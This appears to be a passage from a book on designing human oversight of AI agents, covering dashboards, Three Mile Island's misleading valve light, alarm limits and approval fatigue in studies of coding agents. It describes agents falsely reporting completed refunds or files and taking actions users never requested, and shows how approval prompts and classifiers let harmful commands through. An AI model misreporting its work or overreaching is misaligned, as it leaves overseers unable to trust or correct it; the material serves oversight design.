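The last question has no level because it concerns action, which situation awareness does not cover. An operator can understand a problem fully and still be unable to change it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour (which an exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. A control panel can supply much of the power and knowledge, but it can also weaken motivation if the operator spends eight hours watching green lights.

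Shneiderman approaches the panel from the side of interface design and offers six principles:

- a consistent interface in which people can form, express and revise their intentions
- a continuous display of the objects and actions that matter
- quick, small and reversible actions
- feedback that acknowledges each thing the user does
- progress indicators
- completion reports.

These work well for "What is it doing?" and "What can I do about it?", but none of them calls for showing the system's reasons or limits. That is understandable, since Shneiderman's best examples are lifts and cameras. Passengers don't need to know why a lift stopped at the fourth floor, but a supervisor deciding whether to overrule a refused refund needs to know why it was refused. He fills part of the gap by citing other people's guidelines, including Microsoft's advice to "make clear why the system did what it did".

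Progress indicators also need adapting. An AI agent often has no fixed number of steps, unlike a lift with its fixed number of floors, so "70% complete" would be a guess. A checklist of requirements is less misleading, provided that something other than the agent ticks them off.

An operator needs to know an agent's goal to understand the reason for its actions. Cheng and colleagues describe a first stage in which a person sets the agent's scope, objectives and constraints, followed by an active stage in which the surrounding software keeps a journal of what the agent does. They report no test of this scheme, but it suggests keeping the original instruction on the screen beside the current activity. Otherwise, an operator who arrives halfway through can see that the agent is busy but not whether it is doing the right thing.

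### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

The best-known failure of a control panel happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. High pressure kept the cooling water in the plant's second reactor from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer regulated that pressure, and a relief valve at the top of the tank could open to reduce it. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve opened as intended when the pressure rose that morning but failed to close when the pressure fell, so cooling water escaped through it.

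A light in the control room was supposed to show operators whether this valve was open, but it showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. The system had sent that signal, so the panel indicated that the valve was closed when it was still open.

The light was a safety improvement. The President's Commission found that the plant added it after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. Somebody had recognised that operators needed to know about the valve, but had connected the light to the command signal instead of the valve itself. By Shneiderman's list, the light provided feedback, because it acknowledged a command, but a completion report would have needed a sensor on the valve.

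Other readings conflicted with the light. BTW Media's account of the control room lists unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. Each was consistent with a leak, but the panel did not combine them to show that the reactor was losing water. The operators stopped the leak after about two hours and 22 minutes by closing a second valve further down the pipe.

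A reading that was probably correct also misled them. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and their training had stressed the danger of filling it completely, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. But with steam in the system, that level no longer indicated how much water surrounded the reactor core. A measurement therefore has to be accurate and also reflect what the operator needs to know, during an accident as well as in normal operation.

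Other investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not think this explained why they had turned it down. It found failings in both their training and the equipment, and said the light was one of the things that contributed to the confusion. A better light would have removed one false reassurance and perhaps made the operators more likely to believe the other readings, but we can't say it would have prevented the accident.

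For anything that matters, a panel should therefore display the command and the measured state separately, with a visible warning when they disagree:

| Command | Measured state | What the panel should show |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Closed | Closed |
| Close | Open | Failed to close, with the time of the command |
| Close | No reading | Position unknown |
| None | Open | Open without a command |

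When a sensor stops working, a carelessly designed panel keeps displaying the last value it received, which looks like a steady reading. Each value needs a timestamp, and the panel should mark the value as unknown once it is too old to rely on.

The same rule applies to a household thermostat. Its click confirms that the command has reached the heating, but if the boiler has broken down, only the thermometer will show that the room isn't getting warmer.

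### When an agent reports success

When an AI agent writes "I have refunded your $80", the message may have the same problem as the relief-valve light. It shows only that the agent reported a refund, or at best that it sent a payment request. The payment system may have refused the request, or the agent's report may be false. An operator needs evidence that the agent did not write.

| The agent's report | Evidence that mostly repeats it | Independent confirmation |
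|---|---|---|
| The refund is paid | The agent's log of its request | The payment provider's record of the payment |
| The delivery address is changed | A reply that the request arrived | The address in the warehouse's own system |
| The customer has been told | The text of the message | A delivery notice from the mail server |
| The program passes its tests | The agent's summary | A fresh test run on a computer that the agent cannot alter |

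Even independent confirmation has limits. A delivery notice shows that an email arrived and leaves open whether anybody read it.

A problem similar to the stuck valve occurred in an experiment in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026). Small AI models received a synthetic patient's chart of 98 files and had to produce 15 output files. One model, with four billion parameters, tended to specify file locations in a form that its protected workspace rejected, which probably explains why some of its files never appeared. An operator who watched only the save commands would have counted those files as delivered.

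Zhao and colleagues then had a larger model act as an automated manager. It broke the task into checkable requirements, looked for evidence in the agent's transcript and files, and wrote a report for the agent on what was missing. They ran the task 50 times with each size of model. A single audit raised completion from 44% to 78% for the model with the rejected files, and from 92% to 98% for the largest one. The smallest model improved only from 10% to 26%, since a report of what is missing does not help much if the agent cannot produce the missing work.

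The test was easy for the manager because a program checked whether the 15 files existed, not whether their contents were correct, and the manager stepped in only when the work was already known to be incomplete. The results do not show how often it would raise a false alarm about finished work or approve a file with wrong figures. An AI auditor can also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if it reads the agent's explanation before the evidence. For payments, comparing two records is cheaper, and the agent's explanation is less likely to sway the result.

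### Showing the plan, the reasons and the expected result

Researchers have mostly used simulated military vehicles to test how much of its reasoning a machine should show. Jessie Chen and her colleagues proposed situation awareness-based agent transparency, which applies Endsley's three levels to what the machine displays. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) summarise it as showing people what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next.

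Mercado, Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that best fits the question, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles from a computer. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup, and the participant decided what orders to give. Each participant used three displays, for eight missions each. The simplest showed the plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added the predicted outcome. Outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the agent wrong in three of every eight missions.

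Participants performed better with each addition, and they trusted the agent more and found the display easier to use. Their workload did not rise, by their own ratings or by objective measures, and they did not take longer to respond. This was surprising because earlier experiments had found that people needed more time and effort to use the extra information.

Two features of the experiment limit what a designer can learn from it. First, the agent's first choice was right in only 15 of 24 missions, which gave people a strong reason to read its explanations. Few owners would keep such an agent, and people may stop reading when mistakes are rare. Second, the agent waited for a decision on one mission at a time, which is much more like approving a large refund than monitoring 50 conversations.

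How much an agent's reasons help a supervisor also depends on the type of mistake. In this experiment, participants could know something relevant that the agent had left out, and seeing its reasons would help them notice the omission. Likewise, a supervisor who knows that the shop has just recalled a product can notice that the agent's reasons for refusing a refund don't mention the recall. The supervisor loses this advantage if the agent has misread the order, because its explanation will contain the same error.

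Showing the system's uncertainty has a less obvious benefit. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that operators' trust did not rise further when the display also showed uncertainty. They also concluded that greater transparency need not increase workload. If the system is unsure, a display that leaves trust unchanged or lowers it may be working as intended. The important test is whether operators can tell good recommendations from bad ones, which trust ratings do not measure.

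The research base is also small. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of controlled experiments on the subject. Its final sample had 17 studies, few for a principle that people now apply to ships, aircraft and office software.

### More explanation can mean more agreement

A more transparent display typically helps people use automated advice more accurately, but it can also bias them towards agreeing with that advice, according to earlier findings summarised in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025).

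Both can be true at once. For example, suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad, and a supervisor judges them with a brief display and then with a fuller one.

| | Brief display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted, out of 90 | 81 | 89 |
| Bad recommendations rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 87 | 92 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 4 | 7 |

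The fuller display improves accuracy from 87% to 92%, but the supervisor now accepts seven bad recommendations instead of four. The supervisor also wrongly rejects eight fewer good ones, so the fuller display is worse overall if accepting a bad recommendation does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. For a $20 refund, the two mistakes may be about equally harmful. With a pain pump, accepting a dangerous dose is far worse than delaying a safe one. A designer who tests a panel should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately, because overall accuracy can hide an increase in the more dangerous kind.

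One plausible reason an explanation might increase agreement is that a fluent paragraph is convincing whether or not it is true, and an AI model can write one about anything. Daronnat and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations, which inform a person's own decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide the person to a particular choice. "Approve this refund because the customer qualifies" is prescriptive. A descriptive version would list the delivery date, the return date and the 30-day limit, and leave the supervisor to compare them. The descriptive version is probably safer on a panel, particularly if the dates come from the order database and not from the agent's account.

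### Recent studies of people overseeing AI

Zhao and colleagues also tested AgentGUI, a dashboard for people who run several AI agents at once. It separates each agent's work into an activity feed, a timeline, a log of technical messages and a view of the commands it has run. They compared it with an existing dashboard that offered the same categories of information. Eight participants each studied two recordings of agents at work, one with each interface, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each recording.

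| | Existing dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. The gain in speed was clearest for questions about how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Both interfaces held the same kinds of information, so the arrangement seems to have made the difference. This is useful because rearranging a screen takes little work.

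The sample of eight people is very small, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as rather homogeneous. They point out that one low score of 50% with the older dashboard affected the gap in accuracy. Participants also looked at completed recordings, so the study measured how quickly they found facts, and they did not have to notice a problem or step in. Even the better time, 90 seconds a question, is slow for live supervision. At that rate, answering one question about each of 50 agents would take an hour and a quarter.

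Faas and colleagues' workshops are less precise but closer to the experience of the job. Four groups of people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science supervised an AI model that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could look for the kinds of errors they knew the AI made, or concentrate on borderline cases.

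In discussion, the participants asked for a clear idea of their role, some insight into how the AI had decided, a way to contribute that felt meaningful, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. They then drew paper versions of the interfaces they wanted. Nobody tested whether those interfaces would catch more errors, and people do not always want what helps them. Still, their frustration is informative. A plain list of 82 items encourages people to start at the top and work down, even when they cannot finish. Marking the borderline cases gives them a better place to start, but errors among the confident cases will then receive less attention, so somebody should also check a random selection of those.

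### Instrument or teammate

Designers disagree about how operators should regard the machine. Shneiderman thinks it should be more like a very good instrument, which leaves people in no doubt about its state and their own responsibility. He insists that computers are not teammates, collaborators or partners. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and others have argued for designing people and machines to work interdependently.

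The two camps recommend many of the same features. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) organises its advice under themes that include observability, predictability, directing attention and directability, according to the bibliography of the research network CPS-VO. An advocate of instruments could accept all four. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review from the teammate side, describes a US Air Force system called IMPACT in which an operator chooses a "play", as a sports coach might, and software agents work out which vehicles should do what. The operator can change any part of the play at any time and so remains in charge, which makes this supervisory control despite the word "team".

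An AI teammate starts conversations, whereas an operator has to look at an instrument to learn anything from it. This makes the teammate more useful when the operator is looking elsewhere, but every message also takes some attention. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulation in which one person controlled four vehicles. The workload was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered particularly when the operator had to communicate. Fifty agents that each started conversations would overwhelm an operator.

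The metaphor may also affect how much people check. We give colleagues the benefit of the doubt, and questioning their word can feel rude in a way that checking a pressure gauge does not. Shneiderman objects to IBM's suggestion that a system should "endear itself to the user" and form an emotional bond. His objection seems right for a machine that the user is supposed to supervise, but he supports it with a general view of how people differ from computers and reports no experiment on it.

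A chat transcript treats the agent as a teammate almost by default. It suits an operator who wants to explain a goal in ordinary words or ask why the agent refused a refund. As a display of the current state, it is poor:

- Statements remain on the screen after they have stopped being true. "The parcel is on its way" looks the same an hour after the parcel has come back.
- Claims and facts share the same format. The agent's statement that it paid a refund looks no different from a message confirming the payment.
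- The operator has to read it in order, so nobody can take in 50 transcripts at a glance.

A dashboard, by contrast, shows many agents at once and can keep the measured state separate from the agents' own reports. But it shows only what its designer thought to include, so when something new goes wrong, it may have no field for the cause.

AgentGUI uses elements of both. It draws the agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office, and clicking on a desk opens the timelines and logs. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the office with a plain list, so their results don't show that the office drawing caused the faster answers. But it is sensible to show an overview of all the agents first and keep the full transcript one step away.

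Designers can build a usable panel without settling the philosophical dispute. The dashboard can be the main screen, with each entry linking to the transcript and a chat box for questions the dashboard's fields do not cover. Answers in the chat box should link to the relevant records so that the operator can check, for example, a claim about a payment against the record of that payment.

### A panel for fifty customer-service agents

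In this invented example, the online shop has expanded to 50 agents, with one supervisor on duty. Each agent handles ten conversations an hour, so together they handle 500. If the supervisor spent one minute on each conversation and did nothing else, they would see 60 an hour, or 12%. The panel therefore has to help them choose which ones to open.

The shop holds each refund for 15 minutes before paying it and limits the agents' total refunds to $20,000 a day. These are the fields of the supervisor's live view:

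| Field | Source | Refreshes | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's condition: working, idle, stopped or not responding | The server that runs the agents | Every 5 seconds | Whether to restart an agent or move its customers |
| Current action | The server's log of the tools the agent uses | At each action | Whether to open the conversation |
| Next action and the goal it serves | The agent's plan, labelled as a plan | When the plan changes | Whether to step in before it acts |
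| Reason for a refund, with the order's dates and price | Reason from the agent, facts from the order database | When the supervisor opens the case | Whether to let the refund go ahead |
| Refunds requested, held, paid and rejected | The shop's payment system and the payment provider | Every 10 seconds | Whether to cancel held refunds |
| Contradicted reports | A program that compares agents' reports with the other systems' records | Every minute | Which cases to correct, and whether to suspend an agent |
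| Refunds today, and in the last 10 minutes, against the cap | The payment system's own count | Every 10 seconds | Whether to remove the power to pay refunds |
| Actions that a limit has blocked | The software that enforces the limits | Immediately | Whether a customer is testing the limits or a limit is wrong |
| Customers waiting for a person, with the longest wait | The queue | Every 5 seconds | Whom to answer first |
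| Connections to the carrier, payment and order systems | Test requests from a separate monitoring program | Every 30 seconds | Whether to switch off a function that depends on one of them |
| Current version of the agent and of the return policy | The record of software releases | At each change | Whether a recent change could explain a problem |
| The supervisor's last command, and whether it took effect | Command from the panel, effect from the system it changed | Every second until confirmed | Whether to repeat it or try something else |

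The agent supplies only its plan, its reasons and the reports that the comparison program checks. Everything else comes from systems that would keep working if the agent were confused. The last row applies the lesson of the relief valve to the supervisor's own commands, so the panel should display "stopped" only once the agent has stopped, not as soon as someone presses stop.

The refresh rates depend on how quickly harm can occur. A field that refreshes every minute can delay detection by up to a minute, which is acceptable when the shop holds refunds for 15 minutes. Without the holding period, a minute's delay could cost $1,000 at the rate in the earlier example. But refreshing a number several times a second would make it hard to read, and the supervisor could not act on it that quickly.

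The comparison program needs three possible results, because a refund takes time to appear in the provider's records. A refund is "confirmed" when the provider has a matching payment, and "waiting" while it is still within the normal delay. It becomes "contradicted" if the provider rejects it or if the normal delay passes without a match. Without "waiting", every new refund would look like an error until the provider confirmed it, and the supervisor would soon learn to ignore the field.

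Suppose that at 14:20 the number of contradicted reports rises from zero to six. The supervisor opens the list and sees that six agents have told customers that their refunds were complete, but the payment provider has rejected all six. A panel built from the agents' own reports would have shown six successful refunds. The supervisor also sees that the connections are working, the agents' version has not changed since last week, and all six customers use the same bank. The fault therefore probably lies with the bank, so restarting the agents would achieve nothing. The supervisor switches off refunds to that bank, checks that the change has taken effect and writes to the six customers.

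Each of the 50 agents should keep a fixed position on the screen. If the panel constantly re-sorts them by urgency, the supervisor cannot learn where each one is and may click on the wrong one as the list moves. A short separate list can hold the cases that need attention. The panel should show each agent's state in words as well as colour, because some supervisors will be colour-blind.

Before anyone relies on the panel, someone who did not design it should check that they can use it to answer all seven questions about an agent picked at random. In the table above, the weakest answer is to "How well is it performing?" The supervisor can see contradictions and blocked actions, but a correctly processed payment to a customer who did not deserve it produces neither.

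### The owner's view

That weakness is partly unavoidable, because performance becomes visible only over many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews many outputs and changes the system. Its examples are a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient and a designer who notices that the AI's accuracy has drifted and retrains it. The paper adds a layer of compliance oversight for people who enforce laws and contracts. The framework came out of a seminar of researchers from several disciplines, and the paper presents it as a starting point, not a tested method.

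A slow decline is very hard for a supervisor to notice. At 500 conversations an hour, the agents handle 4,000 in an eight-hour shift. If their error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the number of errors per shift rises from 80 to 120, or from one every six minutes to one every four. A supervisor who is also answering customers wouldn't notice the change, even if every error appeared on the screen, but over a year of daily shifts it would add more than 14,000 errors.

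The owner therefore needs a separate view, with slower measures and different decisions:

| Measure | Source | Period | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations handled correctly | People who check a random sample against the policy | Weekly, with a trend over several months | Whether to widen or narrow the agents' powers |
| Complaints and repeat contacts | Customers, through a channel the agents do not run | Weekly | Which kinds of request to give back to people |
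| Money refunded against policy | Accounts and the sampled cases | Monthly | Where to set the refund limit and the daily cap |
| Results by language and type of customer | The same sample, enlarged for small groups | Quarterly | Whether the agents treat some customers worse |
| Performance before and after each new version | The sample and the release record | At each release | Whether to keep the version or demand a correction from the developer |
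| Time from a first contradicted report to a response | The panel's own log | Monthly | Whether to change the panel or add supervisors |
| Refunds that the supervisor cancelled, and how many were proper | A second person's review | Monthly | What to change in training or in the displayed reasons |

A live view cannot show the fourth row. As Gaube and colleagues note, checking whether a system treats different groups fairly requires comparing many decisions, because a single refusal looks the same whether or not it is part of a pattern.

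Small samples can mislead the owner. If somebody checks 200 conversations a week, an error rate of 2% would produce about four errors and a rate of 3% about six. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so an owner who reacts to each week's figure will mostly be reacting to noise. A trend over three months, based on about 2,600 conversations, is much more informative.

The supervisor does not need these averages on the live screen, where they would take up space and could give false reassurance. A 98% success rate does not show whether the refund in front of them is proper. The owner should not judge the supervisor by the number of interventions alone, since a low number may mean that the agents did well or that nobody was watching.

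The Air Canada chatbot case shows why a shop needs both views. When the chatbot gave Jake Moffatt the wrong rule about bereavement fares, no payment failed and no limit blocked anything, so a live panel would have shown a finished conversation with a satisfied customer. Someone could have found the error by comparing a sample of the chatbot's answers with the airline's published policy, or by counting the complaints that followed. Either check would probably have helped the next passenger who asked, though not Moffatt.

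## Designing alarms and approval requests

The supervisor of the 50 agents caught the six contradicted refund reports because they were looking at the panel when the number changed. If they had been on the phone, the change could have gone unnoticed for ten minutes. An alarm would have alerted them sooner. But each alarm interrupts the supervisor's other work, and people stop responding to a panel that interrupts them unnecessarily. An approval request disrupts work even more, because the agent also has to wait for the answer.

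### When to interrupt and when to record

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades. Their main standard, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation, reserves the word "alarm" for a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. Events that require no response should only be recorded, and those that can wait a few hours should go on a list for later. If harm would occur before a person could respond, an alarm is too late and the machine needs an automatic limit.

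For the online shop, that might give the following treatment (the events are invented):

| Event | What the supervisor can do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pays an ordinary refund | Nothing | Record |
| One report contradicts the payment provider's records | Correct one customer's case | List, to clear during the shift |
| The carrier's system stops replying | Switch off delivery questions | Alarm, medium priority |
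| Six contradicted reports in ten minutes | Suspend refunds before more customers get false news | Alarm, high priority |
| Refunds go out at 20 a minute | Too little, too late | Automatic hold on payments, then an alarm |

An alarm's priority should depend on how serious the consequence is and how long the operator has to prevent it. EEMUA 191, a guide from a UK-based association of industrial equipment users, suggests that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Keeping the top category small matters more than the exact split. Operators should be able to use priority to decide where to start when several alarms arrive together, and they can't if most are marked urgent.

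### Alarm rates and alarm floods

EEMUA 191 also gives the best-known limits on how many alarms one operator can handle. These are the figures that engineers usually quote for the long-term average in normal operation:

| Average rate per operator | EEMUA 191's assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
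| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2 has similar figures, with about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and about two in that time as the most an operator can manage. Both documents are for sale and have gone through several editions, so most people know the limits second-hand, and it is worth checking the current text before putting them in a contract. The limits are rules of thumb from industrial experience, not thresholds found by experiment, but simple arithmetic makes them plausible. If each alarm takes two minutes to deal with, one every ten minutes uses a fifth of the operator's time, and one every two minutes uses all of it.

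A plant can have an excellent monthly average alarm rate and still have an alarm flood on the day when alarms matter most. An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrives faster than anyone can respond, which ISA-18.2 puts at roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds. The operators at Three Mile Island had also faced an alarm flood.

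Alarm floods often have a single cause. If the shop's payment provider goes offline, all 50 agents will fail to pay refunds, and a simple panel will raise 50 alarms. A better panel raises one alarm for the provider and lists the affected agents underneath. Grouping can hide an unrelated fault that happens at the same time, so the panel should suppress only the alarms fully explained by the known cause, and should still record them.

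A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly because a value hovers around its threshold. Designers can reduce chattering by setting the alarm to start at one value and clear at another. For example, an alarm on the daily refund cap might start when refunds waiting for payment reach $900 and clear only when they fall below $800. Operators also need a way to silence a faulty alarm for a fixed time, and the system should record the silence and turn the alarm back on automatically. Otherwise, operators will find an unofficial way to silence it that leaves no record and doesn't turn it back on.

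### What share of alarms are real

An alarm system can meet these limits and still be useless if most of its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are real depends on the rate of harmful actions (p), the share of harmful actions that the detector catches (s), and the share of harmless actions that set it off (f).

share of alarms that are real = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The top of the fraction is the number of real alarms, and the bottom is the total number of alarms, real and false. Suppose the agents take 10,000 actions a day, 0.1% of those actions are harmful, and the detector catches 95% of the harmful ones. The two columns differ only in the false-alarm rate.

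| | f = 2% | f = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 10 |
| Real alarms | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | About 200 | About 20 |
| All alarms | About 209 | About 29 |
| Share that are real | 4.5% | 32% |
| Time to check them, at 2 minutes each | 7 hours | 1 hour |

When only one action in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will still be wrong in more than 19 in 20 of its alarms, because 2% of the harmless actions far outnumber all the harmful ones. If it raises 209 alarms in 24 hours, that is about one every seven minutes, which would count as manageable under EEMUA 191. The guideline's rate limits therefore can't replace a check on how many alarms are real.

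Catching more harmful actions hardly helps here. With f at 2%, a detector that caught every harmful action would raise the share of alarms that are real from 4.5% to only 4.8%. A safer agent lowers that share. If only 0.01% of its actions are harmful, about one alarm in 210 is real. An owner who makes the agent safer without changing the detector should expect that the supervisor will rightly trust the alarms less.

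Cutting false alarms usually means missing more harmful actions. If f can be cut to 0.2% only by letting s fall from 95% to 80%, the detector catches eight harmful actions a day instead of 9.5. If a supervisor with 209 alarms to check stops half of the harmful actions detected, and a supervisor with 28 stops seven of the eight, the less sensitive detector prevents more harm. Whether that happens depends on the supervisor, so the designer has to measure the person and the detector together.

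### Approval requests are alarms too

An agent that asks permission before every action is in effect a detector that flags everything, so s and f are both 100% and the formula reduces to p. With the same invented figures, one request in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, and answering all 10,000 requests at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours. A person who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, and would usually see nothing go wrong when they looked.

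People in this position tend to develop approval fatigue, which means they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best measurements come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The figures below on experience and interruptions are from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), and the other three are from its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

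| Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 97% | How many of them deserved a refusal |
| Plans rejected | 39% | Whether the plans were harmful or just not what the user wanted |
| Sessions that start with prompts switched off | 25% | How many ran where the agent could do little damage |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by the 750th session | Whether people changed or the cautious ones left |
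| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Whether interrupting prevented any harm |

The 97% approval rate shows very little by itself. If nearly all requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows that the same users do refuse things when they have a decision worth making. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed programming style.

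The rise of four percentage points in interruptions can fairly be read in two ways. Anthropic thinks that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that they don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons have more to do with getting the work done than with preventing harm. Claude assigned the reasons itself, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

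### An experiment with a planted command

Researchers can measure whether people refuse the requests they should refuse only if they know which requests those are. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

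Approval fatigue could explain the decline during a session, but not the low starting point, since people who had seen few prompts still missed about five dangerous commands in six. They were probably less careful in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose, than they would be with their employer's database. But people in studies also often try harder than usual. So although the 13.6% figure is good evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, it is a poor estimate of how often they fail at work.

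Anthropic ran the same commands through its automatic screening, called auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. People refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, well below their refusal rate for the rest. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands and missed 110. Human review therefore added almost nothing as a second layer, apparently because the commands that got past the classifier also looked harmless to people.

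Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in the result. It gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this experiment, so nobody can use the formula to calculate what share of its blocks were justified. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and writer Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that screening is better than constant clicking. But he pointed to the 11% of commands that got through and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

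### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Independent studies support the idea of approval fatigue, although none measures it as directly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a fast tool. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and people rarely exaggerate their carelessness, so the true figures may be worse.

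*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the user had approved a request that gave them no way to see what it would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These reports cannot show how often review works, because they leave out cases where the user prevented the damage.

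In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

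| | Approve every action | Automatic screening | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | About 11 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Fatigue can't explain much of this, since 18 requests take only a couple of minutes to answer. Even participants who were asked about every action approved 40% of those nobody had requested. The screening model had referred all seven of these actions to a person, so the approvals in the second group also came from people. Some of the actions look helpful. When asked each time, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and it is debatable whether that was a mistake. Letting it read private messages, as 12 of the 34 did, is harder to defend.

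The rules did worst because they settled so few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide at the moment when they were most inclined to say yes. All three groups reported a strong sense of control. Yan warns that the study cannot show why the third group approved more, because it compares whole designs. Yan also warns that some participants joined that group after the random assignment had ended, though an analysis without them gave a similar result.

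### What each remedy misses

There are four common ways to reduce the number of requests. Each makes the remaining ones easier to take seriously, and each lets a different kind of harm through:

| Remedy | What the person still reviews | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by risk | Actions in categories marked as dangerous | Harm from actions that look routine, or that someone put in the wrong category |
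| Batching | A list of actions at intervals | Early mistakes that later steps build on, and single bad items in a long list |
| Approval of a whole plan | The intended steps, before work starts | Whatever the agent does differently |
| Automatic screening | Actions that the screening program refers | Harm the program does not recognise, and useful work that it blocks |

Approval by risk matches what people already do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. But the system can sort requests wrongly. Yan built a program that used an AI model to sort tools into categories by their descriptions, and simulated a rule that banned one category at a time. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the banned category and stopped 4% of those that did not. Sending doubtful cases to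 a person cut the share of banned tools missed to 11% but raised the share of allowed tools stopped to 7%, which is the same trade-off between s and f. Sorting also misses repetition, such as a run of bad refunds that are each below the shop's limit.

Batching has the least evidence behind it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, because a single early error can spoil the later work. That preference doesn't show that people caught more errors. Batching suits actions that are independent of each other and easy to reverse, such as 30 changes of address, with the unusual ones listed first. When actions take effect immediately, batching only lets people review them afterwards.

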